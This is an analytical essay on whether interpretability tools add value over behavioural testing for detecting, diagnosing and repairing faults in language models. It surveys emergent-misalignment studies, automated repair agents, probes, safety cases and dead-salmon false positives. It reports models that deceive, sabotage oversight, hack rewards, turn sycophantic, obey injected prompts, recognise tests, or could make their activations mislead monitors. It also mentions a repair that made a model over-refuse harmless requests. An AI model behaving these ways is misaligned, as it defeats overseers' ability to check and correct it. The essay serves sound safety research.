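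Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from human text before any fine-tuning. Bad car advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a helpful one, so fine-tuning on it strengthens the malicious and sarcastic characters and brings out the rest of their behaviour too. Conversely, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some of the components whose activity fell most during the bad training relate to helpful-assistant characters and help cause aligned behaviour.

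Steering shows that a component can produce the fault, but not that the fault arose through it. Later work has strengthened this part of the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the persona directions before any misaligned model was made and compared them with matched random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar components in four open-weight models. Steering single components induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these components and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

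The diagnosis is not settled. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable. It proposes repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to preserve its other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious, that would show a shift towards bad characters can happen without this damage.

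### Whether the repair needed the diagnosis

To repair the model that had learned to write insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples, a fiftieth of the number that had caused the problem, reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This repair did not use the sparse autoencoder, and a developer who did not know about persona features would probably have tried the same repair first.

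Behavioural tests also showed where the repair was incomplete. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Correct advice from another field had evidently suppressed the broad misbehaviour more than it suppressed the original fault. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined during retraining, but some remained above their original levels.

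The sparse autoencoder contributed more to early detection. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic-persona component was already substantially more active, but the model scored 0% for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared in the tests when 25% of the health-advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% while the component was more active, but other behavioural tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight in that model.

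This is promising, but if a developer suspects bad training data, reading a sample of it is a better behavioural alternative than the 44 prompts. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But a reviewer might not recognise subtly wrong medical advice, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the absurd ones.

When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or named a well-known jailbreak character. A reader could also have guessed the cause from this behavioural evidence, without any white-box tool. Steering then tested that guess causally, which was not possible by reading alone.

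Wang and colleagues say they progressed faster with sparse autoencoders than with simpler white-box methods, but they acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the fault, a language model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning had been brief and narrow, so its effects were likely to stand out among the changes in the model.

### Tracing an answer to its causes

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires a version without the fault, and it can pick out components that changed but did not cause the fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that can find candidate causes in a single model.

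Let L be the model's loss on a particular answer, which is lower the more likely the answer is. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, d the direction of a sparse autoencoder component, and g the gradient of L with respect to a. The attribution of the answer to the component at that token is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

δ estimates how much the loss would rise if someone reset the component to its average activity. Suppose the component is 2 units above its average and each further unit lowers the loss by 0.1. Then δ is 0.2, so resetting the component should make the answer about 18% less likely. Measuring the rise directly would require a separate run for each of two million components, but one gradient calculation gives estimates for all of them. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between the component's current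 activity and its average.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and looked for the components whose attribution differed most between the two. They used 35 pairs from a model with emergent misalignment and 148 from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. They tested the top 100 components for each fault by steering. For both faults, this method found more components that controlled the fault than the older method of comparing models did.

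Steering towards one component produced more misalignment and more undesirable validation than steering towards any other component tested. That component responded to outrage and extreme political language. Finding this shared component is useful because a developer might otherwise treat flattery and malice as unrelated and repair them separately.

However, the comparison was only with another white-box method. A language model that read the 35 pairs might also have noticed that the bad answers were provocative. Older Claude models could similarly guess the published causes in Karvonen and colleagues' study of natural behaviours. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also did not compare steering with retraining as a way to repair either fault.

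### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Sparse autoencoders have done less well in comparisons with simple methods. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. The linear probes performed very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

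This is consistent with OpenAI's results because the tasks differ. A probe is the natural tool for detecting harmful intent, since researchers know what to look for and can label examples. When they investigate why training on bad car advice makes a model malicious, they have no label for the cause, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates that nobody had thought of.

But sparse autoencoders have also struggled on tasks closer to diagnosis. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that sparse autoencoders initially looked promising for detecting poor-quality data and spurious correlations (where a classifier relies on an accidental feature of its training data), but simple methods then achieved similar results. The researchers do not rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

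Some earlier results on repair were more favourable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions studies in which sparse autoencoders helped remove bias from classifiers or, when labelled data was scarce, outperformed the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Each study examined one example, and some used stronger baselines than others. These results are encouraging, but they give little idea of how often sparse autoencoders would help a developer repair a new fault.

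### Usefulness as the standard

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025 by Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, argued that researchers should work on specific problems and measure progress on meaningful test tasks, rather than aim only to reverse-engineer models. On this view, a method is worth using only if it does better than simpler ones.

One criticism of this standard is that it selects against projects that improve understanding. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then compete with black-box methods that skip it. If only projects that improve a score survive, researchers will abandon some that taught them something about how models work, and may keep others that taught them nothing. For example, a natural language autoencoder might help flag problems without explaining much, because it can describe things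 that are not in the activations and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues defend a similar standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, but leave more room for exploration. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made, which is close to premise 3 of the objection. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with each other. They accept the researcher David Bau's point that nobody knows in advance which techniques will be useful, and do not ask every project to have an immediate application.

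The criticism matters more for research funding than for a developer choosing how to fix a fault this month. A tool that works less well than fine-tuning today may lead to one that works better in five years, but it does not help with the present fault. The pragmatic standard measures added value, which is what matters here, even if it would be a bad way to choose all research.

Orgad and colleagues think the most promising way to repair a fault is what they call a surgical intervention, which means finding the components responsible and changing only those. They argue that this would be better than retraining, which is expensive and may introduce new faults. They admit that surgical interventions are not yet fully practical, and they cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did.

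Their most practical example focuses on the training data instead. Influence functions use a model's gradients to estimate which training examples helped or harmed its performance. Agia and colleagues used them to find harmful demonstrations in robot training, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. In such cases, researchers use a white-box method to diagnose the problem and ordinary training to repair it.

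### Repairs by automated researchers

The claim that retraining is expensive has become less convincing. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that find ways to repair faults in other models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each one by training the faulty model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor. At the reported $4 per agent-hour, 48 hours of work by all five would cost about $960, not counting the processors.

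The researchers measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a repair achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where 1 is a perfect score. If a model was honest in 60% of cases and a repair raised this to 90%, the repair would have closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests, so they could not succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82% for deception, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the results of a test that the agents had never seen.

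Most of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed were behavioural. A method could combine several techniques, so the shares overlap.

| Technique | Share of proposed methods | Reads or alters internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model close to its original behaviour | 63% | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56% | No |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 28% | No |
| Activation steering | 24% | Yes |
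| Penalising unwanted wording | 19% | No |
| Training on the model's own output probabilities | 14% | No |

Steering seems to have helped most with sycophancy. Using only supervised fine-tuning, the agents closed at most 4.5% of the gap when they could create their own data. When they could also train the model to match its own output probabilities from a better context, the figure rose to 18.7%. With no restriction on methods, it reached 26.4%, and Chen and colleagues attribute this last increase mainly to steering. The agents steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the original to imitate it. But each figure comes from a single run. In a related experiment on the same fault, results varied more between repeated runs of one condition than between conditions, so steering's apparent gain of almost eight points could be due to chance.

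Interpretability also had a less direct influence on the repairs for deception. The best proposal from a human researcher cited a study in which copying a small model's activations from a neutral prompt into its processing of a prompt that pressured it raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggested that the model still had the right answer under pressure but did not give it. The researcher proposed training the model to answer pressured questions as it answered neutral ones. The best automated method used the same idea, but the justification for it was behavioural evidence that the model answered correctly when nobody pressured it. That method also changed only the attention layers, because earlier interpretability work had located factual recall elsewhere in the network.

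The study also shows that a repair can remove a symptom without fixing the underlying fault. When the agents optimised for only one test of prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%. Optimising for several tests at once mostly avoided this problem, and discovering the problem required no white-box tools. In a separate experiment on ten faults at once, the highest-scoring repair made the model refuse too many harmless requests, which another behavioural test detected.

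The repaired models followed instructions less well in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each decline was within the margin of error, so the repairs passed the study's check, but a decline in every experiment suggests that the loss was real. A targeted change to the model's internals would have an advantage if it fixed the fault without this loss, but the study did not compare the two methods.

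Most of the repaired models had only two to seven billion parameters. In the test closest to the optimistic scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by creating training data. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This result covers only the ten faults the researchers measured. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already reported in *A3* (March 2026) that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks through fine-tuning.

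These results strongly support premise 4 for faults that developers already know how to measure. They provide less evidence about unknown faults because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an agent has nothing to optimise if nobody has written a test. White-box early warnings could help with unknown faults, but there is a behavioural alternative here too. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose new kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. This could work for faults that users notice, but they might not complain about a subtle error in medical advice.

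### Training and checking with the same signal

Developers can also include an internal signal in the training reward, for example by penalising the model whenever a probe for lying gives a high score. The model may then lie less, but training could also change how it represents lies so that the probe no longer detects them. Both outcomes lower the score, so a low score is weaker evidence of honesty after such training than before it.

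Suppose a behavioural repair leaves a 20% chance that the fault remains. A probe that played no part in the repair flags 90% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. If it does not flag the repaired model, the chance that the fault remains is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

Now suppose the developer had trained the model against the probe, and the probe flags only 10% of models that remain faulty after such training. If this training was no better at removing the fault than the behavioural repair, a model that the probe didn't flag would still have about a 19% chance of being faulty, down from 20% before the check.

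Training against the probe may still be the better choice if it removes the fault more often. With these figures, training alone would have to reduce the chance that the fault remains to below about 2.7%. The developer would then need another way to check this, because the probe could no longer confirm it.

It is uncertain how quickly a signal loses its value when a model is trained against it. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detecting probe kept working during such training, which is evidence that these signals don't always fail. But one case does not show whether the probe would keep working under longer training or in a more capable model. Behavioural tests can lose their value in the same way, as the prompt-injection repair that worked on only one test illustrates.

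A developer can reduce the problem by reserving a second probe for checking, or by training a new one on fresh examples after the repair. This works less well if both probes rely on the same feature of the activations, since training that stops one from detecting the fault may also stop the other. The developer can also use the internal signal to find bad training data, remove the data, and train again from an earlier version of the model. Training then doesn't directly optimise against the signal, although the signal will still become somewhat less reliable if the developer tries many datasets and keeps the one with the lowest score.

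Fine-tuning now repairs many known faults well, so developers often don't need to use their best internal signal in training. Chen and colleagues judged their repairs only by behaviour. For the repairs that used no steering, a white-box check afterwards would provide further evidence, because training had not directly optimised what the check measures.

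## Justified trust and mere reassurance

A white-box check will usually find nothing wrong with a model that behavioural training has already made sound. Under premise 3 of the objection, the check has value only if it changes an outcome or a decision. Defenders of interpretability reply that people can do more with a sound model once they have good evidence that it is sound.

Trusting a model means relying on it for something while accepting that it could do harm. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "contract" for what people rely on the model to do, such as "this model will not discriminate by race". Trust is justified if good evidence supports it. Reassurance is anything that makes people more confident, and it is mere reassurance if it gives them no better evidence.

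Jacovi and colleagues use a similar idea, warranted trust, which is trust caused by the model's trustworthiness, so that making the model less trustworthy would reduce the trust. Suppose someone trusts a model because it has a polished interface. They will often be right, because companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models. But they would trust the model just as much if it got worse, so their trust is unwarranted even if the model always performs well.

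### Two equally safe models

Suppose two hospitals use different AI systems to order medicines, and pharmacists check every order. In fact, neither system will ever place a dangerous order. The first hospital's evidence justifies putting the chance of a serious flaw at 0.1%, while the second's can't justify an estimate below 2%. The checks cost $200,000 a year, and without them a serious flaw would cost $50 million a year, so stopping them makes sense only if the chance of a flaw is below 0.4%.

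The first hospital can stop the checks because its expected loss is only $50,000. The second faces an expected loss of $1 million, so it has to keep paying to guard against a flaw that does not exist. If it stopped the checks anyway, no patient would be harmed, but the hospital would have recklessly risked their lives and been lucky.

The first hospital can also show its evidence to an insurer or a regulator, who would otherwise have to take its word. If it wants to use the system on a children's ward, it can check whether the evidence covers children. When the next version arrives, it can gather the same kind of evidence again. The second hospital was right by luck, which it cannot rely on for the next version. The audit may therefore determine how people can responsibly use a sound model, even though Shah was right that the model would have been fine without one.

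This is a good answer to premise 3, but it leaves open where the evidence should come from. If the first hospital arrived at 0.1% entirely by testing and monitoring behaviour, interpretability added nothing. The defence from justified trust therefore also needs a reason to think that behavioural evidence is not enough, or that white-box evidence would improve on it.

### Whether a good record is enough

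Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Applied to AI, it implies that a good enough record can justify relying on a model that nobody understands. Similarly, doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because it worked. Bloodletting harmed many patients even though doctors had a detailed explanation for it, the theory of the four humours.

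Insisting on explanations can also do harm. If an opaque system misses 50 of 1,000 tumours and one that doctors can follow misses 100, choosing the second for its transparency leaves 50 more patients undiagnosed. Reliabilists can also argue that people usually want an explanation for some further purpose, and that they may be able to achieve that purpose more directly. To learn whether a model treats two racial groups equally, for example, a developer can compare its results on large, representative samples of both.

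The usual objection to trusting a model because of its record is that the record covers only conditions like those in which the model earned it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a record extrinsic and describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation. That trust is justified only if the evaluation data represents the situations in which people will use the model, those situations don't change much over time, and the evaluation measures what the model is trusted to do.

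All three conditions are hard to meet with language models, because the models may recognise when they are being tested, developers keep giving them new tools and tasks, and people can misjudge their answers.

Suppose an assistant has answered ten million questions about hospital bills without a serious mistake, and the hospital then lets it issue refunds. Its record contains no case in which it could give money away. Knowing how it makes decisions might help predict what it will do. Similarly, the discovery that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins explained why it both relieves pain and irritates the stomach. But predictions from a known mechanism often fail in medicine, which is one reason regulators require trials of new drugs, and the hospital would still have to test how the assistant handles refunds.

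Jacovi and colleagues give an example in which an explanation increases justified trust without changing performance. A classifier is right only half the time, but an explanation shows which cases it gets right. Suppose it judges 90% of salaried loan applicants correctly and 10% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. A loan officer who knows this can rely on the classifier for salaried applicants. But a developer could find the same pattern by splitting the test results by type of employment. The explanation adds something only if nobody would have thought of that split, or if the data needed for it is missing.

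Trust can also be intrinsic, based on the model's reasoning rather than its record. Jacovi and colleagues say this requires a person to understand how the model really reaches its decisions, and that process to match the person's expectations of good reasoning. A layperson can't have intrinsic trust in a small decision tree for medical diagnosis, however easy it is to follow, because they don't know how a good diagnosis works. Everyone could be in the same position with AI systems much more capable than people.

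An expectation can be narrow and still be useful. Someone who can't judge a diagnosis can still expect it not to depend on the number of commas in the patient's notes. Similarly, an auditor who can't follow a model's mathematics should still worry if the model represents its own answer as false. White-box tools could therefore support some intrinsic trust in a very capable model, though much less than a full understanding of its reasoning would.

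Interpretability can add a second body of evidence to the behavioural record, but that evidence must also meet the reliabilist's standard. Nobody can see directly that a high probe score means deception, so interpretability tools need their own track record. A probe that has worked only on planted flaws has the same weakness as an assistant that has been reliable only with bills.

### Two checks that may miss the same flaws

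Interpretability does not meet the standard of reliability that behavioural methods are often criticised for missing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares judging deception from a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may be informative but are obviously unreliable. Many people conclude that only interpretability can provide reliable evidence, because internal processes seem harder to fake than answers. But white-box tools miss things, their outputs are easy to misread, and a very capable model might learn to make its activations misleading as well.

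A more modest argument is that white-box checks can add value even if both they and behavioural checks are unreliable, as long as the two fail in different cases. This fits Nanda's expectation that interpretability will improve safeguards as one method among several.

Suppose a behavioural audit and a white-box audit each miss 20% of flawed models. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

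If the two audits are independent and each misses 20% of flaws, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The combined figure could be higher, because flaws that are hard for one method to find may also be hard for the other. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of models are flawed, as the evidence from the second hospital suggests, and that every sound model passes.

| Share of the first audit's misses that the second also misses | Flawed models that pass both | Chance that a model passing both is flawed |
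|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% | 0.08% |
| 60% | 12% | 0.24% |
| 100% (the same misses) | 20% | 0.41% |

In the middle row, the second audit misses only 10% of the flawed models that the first one catches, so it still misses 20% of flawed models overall. With one audit, the chance of a flaw is 0.41%, slightly too high for the second hospital to stop its checks. A second audit would allow the hospital to stop them in the first two rows, but would waste money in the last.

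A tool that misses more flawed models overall can still be the better second check if it catches more of those the first check missed. Suppose a developer's behavioural audit misses 20% of flawed models, and the developer can add either a second behavioural audit that misses 10% or a white-box tool that misses 40%. If the first audit also misses every model that the second audit misses, 10% of flawed models get past both. If the white-box tool's misses are independent of the first audit's, only 8% do. Premise 4 should therefore compare what each method adds to the tests a developer already has, rather than how well each works alone.

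Developers can't assume that a white-box tool will catch what behavioural checks miss. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe complemented a text classifier in detecting misuse. However, misleading programs written by models after RLHF often got past both human judges and a probe.

Black-box methods can also differ from one another. An auditor can read a model's written reasoning, or edit it so that the model seems to have already concluded that it is not being tested. The auditor can also question many copies that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistencies, or fine-tune a copy to be more forthcoming. A fair test of interpretability would compare it with the available black-box method that differs most from those already used.

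Such a test needs many flawed models. Suppose researchers try both audits on 100 model organisms. The first misses 20, and the second misses 12 of those. The best estimate is that 12% of flawed models get past both audits. But only 20 cases show how often the second audit misses what the first missed, so that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and the share of flawed models that get past both could be anywhere from 8% to 16%.

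People who have tried to argue for a model's safety from independent evidence have found it difficult. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about one such effort, describes an early plan to base the safety case on "three largely independent pillars". One would have used evidence about the model's capability to argue that it was not smart enough. The team did not end up using this structure, which the speaker called currently "not that workable".

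### Showing that a flaw is absent

Finding a flaw with a white-box tool is easier than showing that a model has none. The tool in the earlier decision example catches 60% of flawed models and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 12, but a clean result divides them by only about 2.4. For a clean result to divide the odds by 12 at the same false-alarm rate, the tool would have to catch about 92% of flawed models.

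Current tools also examine only part of a model. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features (the concepts that a sparse autoencoder separates) in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may have a billion or more. If so, the search found at most about 3% of the model's features. An auditor who saw no sign of deception in that 3% would have learned little about the rest, though the missing features may be mostly rare or unimportant.

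Researchers don't know how much of a model they would need to understand before finding no sign of deception became convincing evidence that there is none. Models seem to have some clear internal structure surrounded by many special cases and partly learned patterns. Understanding 90% of the model might be enough if deception depends on the clear structure, but even 99.9% might not be enough if deception can arise from many of these smaller patterns acting together.

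Researchers might avoid the risk of something hiding in the parts of a model they don't understand by running only the parts they do. If they understood 99.9% of the model, the result might still be useful, and nothing could hide in the missing 0.1%. But researchers are nowhere near that level for a large model. Parts that seem understood could also still hide something, because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information in the exact strengths of its components that their labels do not describe.

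Like interpretability, behavioural tests cannot prove that a problem is absent, since even 10,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.03%. The two methods have different limits, so it makes sense to use both where the stakes justify it, but that is no reason to expect near-certainty from either or both about a system far more capable than people.

### High-stakes and legally regulated uses

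Amodei argues that our poor understanding of AI already restricts how people can use it. Companies avoid it in many financial and safety-critical settings because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He thinks better interpretability could greatly improve their ability to set bounds on possible errors. In some areas the obstacle is legal. A lender that has to explain its mortgage decisions can't use a model whose decisions nobody can explain, however accurate it is.

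The mortgage case is the clearest exception to premise 3, because a lender can legally use even a perfectly sound model only if it can explain the model's decisions. But the lender might not need interpretability to do this. It could change one detail of an application at a time and tell the applicant which changes would have reversed the decision. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of explanation the law requires, and Amodei does not show that it requires an account of the model's internal states. The lender could also use a simpler model that people can follow directly, if it were accurate enough.

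His claim about safety-critical uses is harder to support with current evidence. To bound a model's possible errors, a developer again has to show that something is absent, in this case certain kinds of mistake. Engineers have struggled to do this even for conventional software, which they can read line by line. White-box tools could still reduce the uncertainty enough to make some uses acceptable, as the second audit did for the hospital.

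Amodei hopes for a "true 'MRI for AI'" that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weak points that attackers could exploit. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment worked. They would have to keep the scan reliable, since training a model against a signal can make the signal unreliable. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

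The results from AuditBench and the study of natural behaviours suggest that the tools they tested were far from that goal. Both studies used open-weight models and published tools, so Anthropic's own methods may be better. Amodei thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

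### Evidence in a safety case

A safety case puts the argument for trusting a system in a form that other people can check. Anthropic adopts the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that such arguments come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems pose no unacceptable risk, and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

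The owner of a model that is aligned by luck could state an objective and a scope, but would have little evidence that the model meets the objective within that scope. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It wants a clear, checkable argument that ideally puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and says a complete argument could easily run to hundreds of pages.

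In September 2026, after several incidents with its own agents, OpenAI published guidelines for the evidence it wants when it trains frontier models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not the use of finished models. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

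The guidelines ask developers to do the following:

- Review training data with AI agents and by hand, and penalise models that exploit their tests.
- Measure alignment, including under worst-case conditions, and block progress if evaluation awareness passes a set threshold.
- Hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
- Attack the containment systems using versions of the model taken from the training run.
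- Keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter, and monitor the agents live, with an automatic pause before harm occurs.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that the guidelines provide for written dissents and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. None of the measures in these two accounts requires access to the model's activations, though a developer could use a probe to track evaluation awareness. This supports the objection, because OpenAI was responding to serious failures of its models and still relied mainly on behavioural evidence and containment.

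Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if it then abandons the attempt for strategic reasons. Interpretability could contribute here, because a model's actions won't reveal a plan that it drops before acting, and its written reasoning may not include it. A white-box tool might detect the plan, but a developer would need good evidence that the tool was detecting intent and not just a dangerous topic.

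By November, OpenAI had begun to act on the idea. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access.

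These reviews make justified trust valuable in practice, because a sound model can't be released yet if there is too little evidence that it is sound. OpenAI accepts that the requirements slow its releases. It also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If models became harder to monitor in this way, the case for adding white-box evidence would strengthen even if their behaviour had not worsened.

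### Explanations of random networks

White-box evidence can also increase people's confidence without giving them better reason for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis seemed to show that parts of its brain responded to human emotions, but the researchers had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. If an analysis tests 10,000 points and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 will seem active even if none are.

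The AI equivalent is to analyse a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which many popular tools, including probes and sparse autoencoders, produced plausible explanations of such networks. In their own tests, the researchers trained probes on BERT, an older language model, and on 100 copies with random weights. They then calculated

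p = (1 + number of random copies on which the probe did at least as well) / 101.

A small p means that the trained network contains more of the information than chance and the network's design would explain.

Probes on every layer of the trained model classified 1,000 film reviews as favourable or unfavourable much better than guessing. The later layers showed signs of an improvement over the random copies, but no layer's results differed significantly from theirs. The words of a review reveal a lot about its sentiment, and some of that information remains even after the text passes through a random network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

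A third test shows that some findings survive this comparison. The researchers used a small language model, Pythia-160M, to predict the locations of places from their names. The layer that first represents the words accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after random layers, but the trained model's final layers did clearly better, so the model had evidently learned something about geography beyond what the words alone provided.

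A probe that gets its information from the words in a prompt may still be useful to a developer who wants an alarm for harmful prompts, as long as the alarm works in use. But the same probe could badly mislead a developer who wants evidence about a model's aims, because it might give similar results for a network that has no aims.

A tool can also measure something accurately and still mislead its users. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The network's outputs stay the same when B is switched off, so A looks like the whole mechanism. The same happens with B if A is switched off instead. If the output were a harmful behaviour, a developer might remove A and believe the problem was solved, while the behaviour continued through B.

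A behavioural test would expose this mistake if the behaviour were common, but might not if it were rare. A better white-box experiment would also expose it. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the real network outputs 1, whereas an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Finding the right experiment is easy with two nodes, but it is an unsolved problem in a large network with many redundant paths.

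Most of the paper's remedies take little effort. Researchers should compare their results with random or scrambled networks, state how uncertain they are, and say which other explanations they have not ruled out. Even 20 random copies can be enough to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since the lowest possible p is then 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper also acknowledges an advantage of behavioural benchmarks, which measure how well a model does on a given set of tasks. That has a single answer, whereas several explanations of the mechanism behind the model's behaviour may fit the evidence equally well.

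### How people respond to explanations

People can also trust a sound explanation more than it deserves. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists with some mathematical understanding of the models developed unwarranted trust in them. Smith-Renner and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a different setting. Ghassemi and colleagues describe an interface that made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

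These studies all predate current language models and the tools for examining them, and Jacovi and colleagues call this area of research underdeveloped. They also warn that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing useful, because nobody is taking a risk. Behavioural scores can create false confidence too, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect honeypot score might have done. Still, an explanation may be especially persuasive because it seems to show what causes the good behaviour.

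Overtrust could make a useful tool harmful. Suppose the second hospital in the earlier decision example runs the white-box tool, and it raises no alarm. The chance of a flaw falls from 2% to about 0.85%, which is still high enough to justify the pharmacists' checks. But if an impressive report convinces the hospital that the chance is only 0.2%, the hospital will stop checks that it would have kept without the tool. It will save $200,000 but accept an expected loss of about $430,000.

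Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring this problem by recording how much people trust a model, changing how trustworthy it is, and seeing how far their trust changes. A developer could test the board that approves its releases in this way, by giving it white-box reports on a well-tested model, a model organism and a network with random weights, without saying which is which. If the board trusted all three about equally, the reports would be providing mere reassurance. The trial would need little new work, but it could only show how the board responds to flaws that researchers already know how to plant.
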